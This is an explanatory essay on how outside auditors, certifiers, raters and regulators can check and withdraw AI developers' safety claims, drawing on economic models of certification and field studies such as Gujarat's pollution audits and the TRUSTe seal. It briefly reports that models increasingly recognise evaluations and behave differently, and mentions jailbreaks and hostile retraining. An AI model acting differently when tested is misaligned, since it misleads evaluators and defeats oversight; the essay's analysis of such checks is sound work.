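# Checking and removing unsupported safety claims by AI developers

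## What AI developers claim about safety, and who could check it

A safety claim is any public statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that a product, model or company practice is safe, fair, secure or responsible. Developers regularly make such claims by publishing test scores, describing safeguards, reporting that they followed their own rules, and displaying certificates. Parents, corporate buyers, investors and governments act on these claims, but few of them can test one themselves. The checking therefore falls to outside bodies such as auditors, certifiers, ratings groups, app stores and regulators, most of which have much more experience with finance or consumer goods than with AI. These bodies have to find out whether a claim is supported by evidence and, if it isn't, get it withdrawn. A body may be well placed to do one of these but have no power to do the other.

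A safety claim now before a Florida court illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced a web page for parents of teenagers who use its chatbot, ChatGPT, which the page describes as "built with safety in mind". Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of the page, followed by a two-word paragraph: "Not so." By September, the state was asking for an order to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it has built protections for minors into its products, including tools that let parents monitor their child's use, according to CBS News' *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging company could have minimized harms caused by ChatGPT*.

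Taken literally, the slogan describes an intention, so almost no evidence could refute it. OpenAI can point to safeguards that exist and Florida can point to users who died, and both can be right. The text beneath the slogan is more definite. In *Shape how ChatGPT works for your family*, which circulates in an unofficial copy, OpenAI writes that it works with experts, tests its safeguards and updates its systems regularly, and trains ChatGPT to avoid showing harmful material. Someone with access to dated test logs could check most of this. Florida's most checkable allegation is also about testing. The state alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, released in May 2024, one week of evaluation when it needed months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted longer. If true, this counts against "we test safeguards" as a general description of the company, although the launch came more than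 a year before the parents' page went up. Harm to users does not by itself prove that anyone skipped a test, since safeguards that pass tests can still fail.

### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims fall into roughly four kinds, and each needs different evidence. Much of the confusion in disputes about these claims comes from treating them all alike.

Some claims give a figure for a product's measured performance. Workado advertised its software for spotting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, alleged that independent testing had put the figure at 53 percent on general-purpose writing. The software's model had been trained to classify academic prose. Checking such a claim requires the test material, the scoring rule, the margin of error, and some reason to think the test resembles how customers will use the product.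 Developers and researchers often leave these out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models), which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A benchmark's scoring rule can mislead even when every number is correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether each of 571 records of AI agents at work is unsafe. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's "unsafe" verdicts are right) and recall (how many of the unsafe records it catches). The benchmark's makers label 52.7 percent of the records unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527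 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored got less than that, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could to some degree tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore truthfully report a score of 0.690 on a safety benchmark for a program that gives every record the same answer.

A claim about a property of a model describes what the model will or will not do, whoever is using it, for example that it gives no meaningful help with weapons. In 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with weights that anyone can download and alter. It concluded that even a malicious actor who retrained them would not bring them up to the level of danger in biology or cyberattack that it classes as "High". Testing can support this claim only up to a point, because no test can cover every possible attempt. The useful evidence is an account of who tried to make the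 model misbehave, with what skill and access, for how long, and what happened.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two ways the company gathered evidence of this sort. For gpt-oss, its own staff did the hostile retraining. Outside reviewers spent several weeks criticising the method, and OpenAI then changed parts of it. The reviewers did not rerun the experiments because, according to OpenAI, the necessary infrastructure is scarce outside large laboratories. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice. This is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but the scores are still experts' guesses about novices. Another problem with all such tests is that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*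 (2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently than in ordinary use.

A claim about conduct, such as "we followed our safety framework", concerns the company. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Testing the model cannot settle such a claim; checking it takes internal records, dated approvals and interviews with staff. For example, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI that might turn against people, but Florida's complaint alleges that the team received 1 to 2 percent, most of it on the company's oldest hardware. An auditor with the allocation logs might resolve this quickly. The state's lawyers did not have the logs and relied on a *New Yorker* investigation. Breaking a promise does not mean it was false when made, but a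 company's report that it kept a promise can be false.

Lastly, developers point to badges and memberships, such as a certificate, a seal or a signature on a pledge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks. It is usually easy to check that a badge is genuine, because the issuer can confirm it, but readers often misunderstand what it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns management processes and does not establish that any model is safe, and a signature on a pledge shows only that the company signed it. A badge is a kind of label, a short public sign that stands for a longer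 claim, and most people will never read the longer claim.

### False claims and unsupported claims

A safety claim is unsupported if the developer lacked adequate evidence when making it, whether or not it later proves true. For example, a developer makes an unsupported claim if it announces, without testing, that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. A supported claim can also turn out to be false. A developer might test carefully, publish in good faith, and learn a month later that somebody has found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the model's refusals. The developer should then correct the claim, but it did nothing wrong in making it.

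Showing that a safety claim is unsupported takes different proof from showing that it is false. US advertising law has for decades required a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it, so the FTC can ask for the company's evidence and need not show that the product fails. This approach looks more promising for AI, because nobody can demonstrate that a model never gives dangerous help, but anyone with the authority to ask can find out what tests its developer ran. However, experts have not agreed on how much testing is adequate for a claim about a model's properties, so whether a claim is "unsupported" can become a matter of opinion. The rule also covers only claims definite enough to need evidence. American courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer takes for fact, and a company's statement that its product was "built with safety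 in mind" is at least close to puffery.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

People suspected companies of advertising virtues they lacked long before AI. Writers usually trace the word "greenwashing", for overstating the environmental merit of a product or company, to a 1986 essay by the environmentalist Jay Westerveld about hotels that urged guests to reuse towels to help the environment but did little else to protect it. The term "ethics washing" followed in the late 2010s, when technology companies and governments were publishing many sets of principles for ethical AI. In 2018, critics such as the legal scholar Ben Wagner suspected that these principles served to keep binding law away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the charge of ethics washing in 2019. He complained that the group's guidelines had lost their "red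 lines", the uses of AI that nobody should ever permit.

By 2022, writers on LessWrong, a web forum used by many AI safety researchers, were using "safetywashing" to mean presenting work or products as safer, or as more relevant to safety, than the evidence supports. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked statistically, across dozens of models, whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rose with general ability. Around half did, including common tests of truthfulness, alignment with human preferences and resistance to older, fixed sets of trick inputs, so a developer could report "safety progress" merely by training a bigger model. Tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks mostly did not track ability, while sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and knowledge useful for weapons got worse as models improved.

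Those models are now several generations old, and the individual correlations may well have changed. Later work has moved to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, and the results there are less consistent. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it labelled nearly every record unsafe. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, with no separate credit for refusing, so a model that isn't capable enough to finish the task presumably also counts as safe.

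Tests that measure different things can be expected to disagree, and Wang and colleagues say that the disagreement invalidates none of them. But it lets a developer choose the benchmark on which it looks best, and there are many to choose from. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40, of which 34 run in simulated environments and 24 measure safety alone.

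### The chain of checkers

Six kinds of organization can check a developer's claim for the people who rely on it. The arrangement below is usual in other industries, but parts of it are still missing in AI.

| Checker | What it does | Who usually pays it | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements | Its members and buyers of the standard | The standard |
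| Accreditor | Approves certifiers or auditors | The bodies it approves | That approval |
| Certifier or auditor | Examines evidence against a standard or a claim | The developer | Its certificate or opinion |
| Rater | Grades developers or products | Donors, subscribers, sometimes the rated company | Its grade |
| Intermediary (app store, index provider, leaderboard) | Lists or ranks products | Sellers, users or advertisers | The listing |
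| Regulator | Applies the law | Mostly taxpayers | Permission to sell, where the law requires it; it can also seek fines and orders |

The upper half of the table covers Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard written by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, approved a firm called Schellman to certify against the standard, and Schellman issued the certificate to Anthropic. Schellman could withdraw the certificate if it found that Anthropic had let its processes deteriorate, and the accreditor could withdraw Schellman's approval if Schellman became careless.

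People use the names for these activities loosely. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence to establish whether claims are accurate or an organisation meets a standard. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a set standard, and it normally rests on an audit. (A third party is neither the maker of the claim nor a customer of the maker.) Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the certifier or auditor. A rating is a graded judgement, often made from public information without the rated company's consent, so it can cover companies that would never volunteer for an audit, but in less depth. Delisting is the removal of a product or company from a list, or the withdrawal of its label, by whoever controls the list or label. Enforcement is the use of legal power, which can make a developer remove its own claims. A certifier, rater or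 app store can take back only what it gave. If Schellman cancelled a certificate, the developer's own statements about safety would stay on its website until the developer chose to delete them or a regulator or court made it do so.

The checkers in the table are mostly paid by those they check. OpenAI is unusually open about its arrangements. It offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and no payment depends on the result. But it also reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released class an assessor's work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require written approval before publication. Several evaluations that sound critical have been published under these terms, including the research group METR's report on GPT-5, so OpenAI evidently doesn't use approval simply to block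 criticism. But outsiders cannot see what OpenAI held back, if anything, so they cannot tell whether a favorable record omits problems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central defect of present practice. It says that most outside assessment relies on public information, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. It proposes audits that use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Each audit would state an assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusions deserve given the auditors' access and effort. An accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, would supervise the auditors and could bar careless ones. Several of the paper's contributors work for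 organisations that assess AI models or hope to, and would gain from such a market. To limit conflicts of interest, the paper asks for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods between jobs at developers and jobs at auditors, and standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. It is less settled on payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors.

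## Economic theory: when a label can be trusted

### Why buyers need a label

A buyer who cannot see quality will not pay extra for it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows with a used-car example that this can stop trade entirely. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But only the owners know which cars are good. At a price p, owners will sell only cars worth p or less to them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2. Buyers value that average at 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of the price, so they refuse to buy. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw, and no car sells at any price. If everyone could see quality, and buyers had enough money, trade would create on average half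 a unit of value per car.

Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade it drives away. In his used-car example, the quality of each car is fixed, but an AI developer chooses whether to do the work behind its claim, which makes the problem worse. Suppose proper safety testing costs $3 million, and customers would together pay $5 million more for a model they knew had been tested. A developer that tests keeps $2 million, and one that falsely claims to have tested keeps all $5 million. Once customers suspect that half the claims are empty, they will pay only $2.5 million more, which is less than testing costs. The honest developers then stop testing, and the premium falls to nothing.

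Several institutions help markets work when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers avoid the same seller next time, and a licence shows that somebody has examined the seller. Brands work only if customers eventually find out what they bought. A car owner finds out within months, but a parent may never learn how a chatbot would have answered a suicidal teenager, and the victims of a model that helps criminals are mostly not its customers. Economists call a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it a "credence good". Buyers of such products depend much more on third-party labels, so it matters more how often those labels are right.

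### How often a label is right

Suppose that 1,000 developers apply for a safety label and 30 percent of them deserve it. A lax auditor and a strict auditor would each pass 95 percent of the deserving developers. The lax auditor would also pass 40 percent of the rest, and the strict one would pass 10 percent.

| | Lax audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving developers that pass | 95% of 300 = 285 | 95% of 300 = 285 |
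| Undeserving developers that pass | 40% of 700 = 280 | 10% of 700 = 70 |
| Labels awarded | 565 | 355 |
| Share of labels that are right | 285 / 565 = 50% | 285 / 355 = 80% |

Both auditors recognise 95 percent of good developers, yet the lax auditor's label is right about half the time and the strict auditor's about four times in five. The lax auditor wrongly passes 280 developers, so even if it passed every deserving one, its label would be right only 52 percent of the time. A label's reliability also depends on how many applicants deserve it. If only 10 percent do, the strict auditor awards 95 labels rightly and 90 wrongly, and its label is hardly more reliable than the lax auditor's was in the earlier example. So a label for a difficult property that few developers have achieved needs a much stricter audit than a label for something most of them already do.

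Failing even the lax audit is strong evidence against a developer, since 420 of the 435 developers that fail deserve to. This assumes that every developer applies and that the public can see who failed, and neither is usually true of voluntary labels.

### How strict a certifier wants to be

An auditor may have financial reasons to prefer a lax audit. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of what it learns to make public. In a class of such markets, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

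A simplified case shows why. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay the average quality they expect, and checking costs nothing. With a pass mark of 50, certified products average 75 and the others 25, so the certifier can charge 50 for a certificate. Half the sellers qualify, so it earns an average of 25 per seller in the market. If the pass mark drops almost to zero, certified products average about 50, and buyers assume the few uncertified ones are worthless. The certifier can still charge about 50, but nearly every seller qualifies, so its income doubles to almost 50 per seller. If it published exact scores instead, its most profitable fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, for an income of 12.5 per seller. The most profitable certificate therefore gives buyers almost no information, but nearly every seller buys it because buyers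 would assume an uncertified product was worthless.

The result depends on quality being fixed in advance. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal more when it must give producers a reason to invest in quality. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier does increase this incentive, although producers still supply less quality than they would if buyers could see everything. Testing and safeguards are investments, so the extreme result probably overstates the problem for AI. But pass-or-fail labels with private details are common. *Coarse Grades* observes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star mark, which shows only that an appliance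 met a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the appliance's energy use and expected cost.

### Shopping for a kind rater

In Lizzeri's model, competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for credit rating agencies, which had given top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The issuers of those securities paid the agencies, typically only if the rating was published.

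In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one has some chance of default. A rater sets its fee, receives an imperfect private signal of quality, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer can buy and publish the rating or drop it. "Sophisticated" investors understand the incentives this creates, while "trusting" investors take any published rating at face value. If an investment defaults, investors discover whether the rater ignored its own signal and, if it did, disregard its later ratings.

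No issuer will pay for a bad rating, so a rater that receives a bad signal earns a fee only if it inflates the rating. It does so when the fee exceeds its expected loss of future business, which is the chance that the signal is right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of that business. For example, if the signal is 80 percent accurate, a quarter of bad investments default, and the future business is worth $10 million, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $2 million. A rater charging less than that stays honest. If only 2 percent of bad products failed visibly, the expected loss would be $160,000, and almost any substantial fee would exceed it. Errors in many safety claims are similarly unlikely to be noticed. If an auditor wrongly certifies that a model gives no useful help with weapons, nobody may ever discover the mistake, so concern for its reputation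 gives the auditor little reason to be careful.

Adding a second rater can make things worse even if both are honest. If signals are 80 percent accurate, a bad product has a 20 percent chance of a mistaken good rating from one rater and a 36 percent chance of at least one from two (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The issuer publishes the good rating and withholds the other. Bolton and colleagues find that one honest rater is better for the market than two, though two honest raters are still better than one that inflates. The same problem affects the strict auditor in the earlier example. If undeserving developers can try three such auditors whose mistakes are independent, and pay only for a pass, 27 percent of them (1 − 0.9³), or about 190 developers, will get a label. Nearly all of the 300 deserving developers also pass, so the label is right only 61 percent of the time.

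The two models reach different conclusions about competition mainly because they make different assumptions about buyers and about what raters commit to. Lizzeri's certifier commits to a disclosure rule, and his buyers draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate. The credit raters make no such commitment, and some of their investors never ask who else looked at the product. Companies that buy AI through procurement staff may behave like Lizzeri's buyers. Parents choosing a chatbot are surely more like the trusting investors, and competing safety raters could easily mislead them unless something prevents developers from shopping for favorable ratings.

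In the model, two rules together would prevent both inflated ratings and shopping for ratings. The first is that the issuer pays upfront, whatever the result, which removes the rater's reward for inflating. New York's attorney general got the three main agencies to agree to this in 2008. The second is that the rater must publish every rating an issuer pays for, which stops issuers from shopping for a better one. A rater that already has its money may skimp on the work, so Bolton and colleagues also want oversight of its methods. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors come close to meeting the payment rule, because payment does not depend on the result, but they do not meet the publication rule, because OpenAI has the right to approve what the assessors publish. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a related change in who pays, and independence rules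 in audit laws address the same conflict of interest.

Another option is to reward auditors for the problems they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this for AI and finds that it can backfire. If developers behave well whenever they expect a good audit, good auditors find little and earn little, so nobody invests in better methods. The paper recommends that governments pay auditors by default and withhold the money when an auditor misses something it should have caught. Somebody must then be able to catch the auditor's mistakes, a job Brundage and colleagues would give to an "auditor of auditors".

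### Labels of unknown difficulty

The analysis so far assumes that buyers know what standard a label stands for. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) drops this assumption. If quality and the pass mark are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers who know the pass mark s expect a labelled product to have a quality of (1 + s)/2, which averages 3/4 over all possible pass marks. Buyers who don't know it have to estimate the quality and the standard together. Seeing a label suggests to them that the standard was easy, so they lower their estimate of the pass mark from 1/2 to 1/3 and expect a quality of 2/3. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. It is strongest for firms with bad reputations, because buyers distrust any standard that such a firm can meet. A developer with a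 poor safety record whose latest model is safe therefore gains little from a label, even though this is when it most needs one.

More labels make this worse. A buyer who cannot rank the labels can conclude only that the product met the easiest of them. In the same set-up with ten labels, the buyer's estimate for a labelled product is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a product picked at random. The same problem may apply to the 40 safety benchmarks that now exist for AI agents, since few customers could say which of them are hard. Even a single label can vary in difficulty between product types. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a 2010 report that 89 percent of televisions qualified for Energy Star, but only 11 percent of light fixtures did.

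Their remedy is to make one label the expected one, through publicity or law, so that buyers can infer something from its absence. This works even if buyers remain unsure how demanding the label is. They also find that buyers can learn how hard a label is to earn from the share of firms that hold it, if there are many firms and every eligible one applies.

### When a false claim pays

A false claim is profitable when the gain from it exceeds the chance of detection times the loss on detection. Suppose a false safety claim brings a developer $8 million in extra sales. If a regulator catches the claim, the developer loses $40 million to the fine and refunds, and another $160 million if an app store then delists the product. The chance of detection is the share of claims that anyone audits in a year times the share of false ones that an audit catches. The lax auditor in the earlier example catches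 60 percent of the false claims it audits, and the strict one catches 90 percent.

| Claims audited | False claims caught | Chance of detection | Expected loss, fine only | Expected loss, fine and delisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 6% | $2.4m | $12m |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | $3.6m | $18m |
| 2% | 60% | 1.2% | $0.48m | $2.4m |
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% | $0.72m | $3.6m |

A false claim is unprofitable only where auditors check a tenth of claims and the store delists products, and in those rows even the lax audit is enough. When audits are rare, delisting isn't enough, and the loss would have to exceed $440 million (8 / 0.018) before the strict audit deterred anyone. Developers must also believe that the store will delist them. If it removes only half the products that regulators catch, the average loss falls to $120 million. Six percent of that is $7.2 million, which is less than the $8 million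 gain, so lying is profitable again.

A regulator that can't check everyone has to choose whom to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for people or firms that misreport facts to get a better outcome. Its guarantees do not yet extend to a finite number of firms, to noisy or partial checks, or to richer kinds of penalty. An AI regulator would face all three, so it could not yet rely on the theory to set its audit schedule.

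Heavier penalties can also lead companies to withhold true information. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company with two activities, each of which turns out well with probability r. The manager learns each result in time with probability θ, and can publish or withhold it but cannot lie. An activist investigates any company that publishes one good result and nothing else, and may punish it for hiding a bad one. Without the activist, a manager with one good and one bad result publishes only the good one. Once the expected penalty is at least as large as the most the company could gain by doing this, the manager publishes both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if r is above it.

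For θ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.67. A company with a good reputation (r = 0.8) goes quiet, because investors already expect good results from it and a bad one would hurt. A company with r = 0.5 publishes everything. If θ rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.91 and both companies publish, because investors no longer believe that a silent manager is uninformed. So well-regarded developers with patchy internal testing are the most likely to go quiet under threat of audit. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 could help if it makes a developer keep better records. But managers in the model gain nothing by installing such a system, so Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments may have to push them to do it.

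Lyon and Maxwell cite a finding that companies in polluting industries disclosed more about their carbon emissions when shareholders pressed them. This supports the prediction that exposed companies disclose more. It doesn't show that admired companies fall silent, which remains a theoretical result. Companies can stay silent only where disclosure is voluntary, so a law requiring developers to publish specified test results would remove that option.

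### Weekly updates and a handful of developers

In these models, people buy the same product that was rated, but AI developers may change a product every week. Suppose each weekly update has a 2 percent chance of breaking the property that the auditor checked. The property then has a 59 percent chance (0.98²⁶) of surviving 26 weeks. Unless some updates also repair faults, the strict auditor's label, which is right 80 percent of the time on the day of issue, is by then right about 47 percent of the time. Monthly rechecks would keep it above 70 percent. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out raters' later upgrades and downgrades. For AI labels, these may matter more than the first grade.

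The small number of leading developers undermines other parts of the theory. An auditor with five possible clients risks losing a fifth of its market whenever it fails one, and the credit model predicts that raters inflate ratings more for clients that matter more to them. Buyers also can't learn much about a standard from five results. If half of all developers would fail a standard, at least four of a random five would still pass about 19 percent of the time (6/32), so a label that four of the five leading developers hold might be easy or fairly hard to earn.

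The small number of developers helps deterrence, though, because nobody needs to pick five companies by lottery. If auditors examined all five developers' safety claims every year, even the lax audit would catch 60 percent of the false ones. The $40 million loss alone would then cost a dishonest developer $24 million on average, three times what it gained from the claim.

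## Experiments and field studies of auditors and labels

Economic theory predicts that an auditor will be lenient with a client that chooses and pays it. This is hard to test, because someone who could see the facts would rarely need the auditor. Pollution audits are easier to check, because a second engineer can visit the same factory a few days later and repeat the measurements. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment is probably the best evidence on whether changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked makes them more honest.

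### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a licensed auditor, which sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor that files false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings. The regulator believed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

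Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
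- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. The engineers' readings showed no such cluster, so the plants were not simply aiming for the limit.

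| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus engineers' share | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so their reports under each could be compared. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, which suggests that the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

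Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. At plants under the usual system, auditors also reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients in that group. Neither comparison was randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent readings, and rechecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose whom to hire.

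About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

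The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing. Under both systems, around 30 percent of plants filed no report, although they could legally be closed for this. Some of these weren't eligible or had shut down, but the researchers suspect that, under the usual system, the dirtiest plants were especially likely to avoid auditing.

How much of this carries over to AI depends on the kind of claim. A performance figure is the closest match, because a second tester can rerun the same test on the same model if the developer has kept that exact version. For a claim about conduct, a second auditor could read the same logs and interview the same staff. Claims that a model will never do something are much harder to check this way. Two competent teams trying to break a model will find different weaknesses, so a difference between their reports does not show that either team was careless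 and cannot be used to calculate an accuracy bonus.

The audit market is also different. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and each visit took about a day. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and they may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in settings like this should stay with a client for longer than a year. Developers would surely also resist random assignment on security grounds, because they would have to show unreleased models to an auditor they did not choose.

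A central pool for paying auditors looks easier to copy, for instance through a levy on developers. OpenAI pays its assessors regardless of their conclusions, but this achieves only part of the effect because OpenAI still chooses them and can decline to rehire a harsh one. It would also help to know what AI auditors charge and how many hours they work, since in Gujarat the price of an audit was a warning sign before anyone had rechecked the readings.

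### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but most labels are voluntary, so a label's value also depends on who applies for it. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year, and websites displayed it on registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay were among the holders. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

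To see how sites actually behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed any programs the site offered on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. His sample was about half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

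| | Sites | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The certified sites were therefore more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

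Of the sites with the seal, 94.6 percent were trustworthy, compared with 97.5 percent of the sites without it, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. A label is evidence of quality only if deserving applicants are more likely to hold it than undeserving ones, and here 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. A certifier of AI products that advertises a low failure rate among its clients has shown very little until someone measures the failure rate among everyone else.

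TRUSTe seems to have become less selective as it grew. Of its 28 members in January 1998, none later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, while 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. The early figures are approximate because Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour. This pattern fits his suggestion that reputable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, and less reputable sites then paid to benefit from it. TRUSTe also rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites a report of two revocations in ten years, and TRUSTe demanded no changes from members in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

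A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did somewhat better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of the 287 certified sites in the sample failed the tests. Edelman takes this as evidence that stricter screening works, but the evidence is thin. The difference from uncertified sites is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites are estimated to be more likely to fail than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates in all and closed to new applicants soon after Edelman drafted the study.

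TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Its rules concerned privacy and consent, so a site could send users hundreds of emails a week, with their agreement, and still qualify. The study therefore doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, but it does show that users were wrong if they read the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, as many presumably did. People could make the same mistake about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

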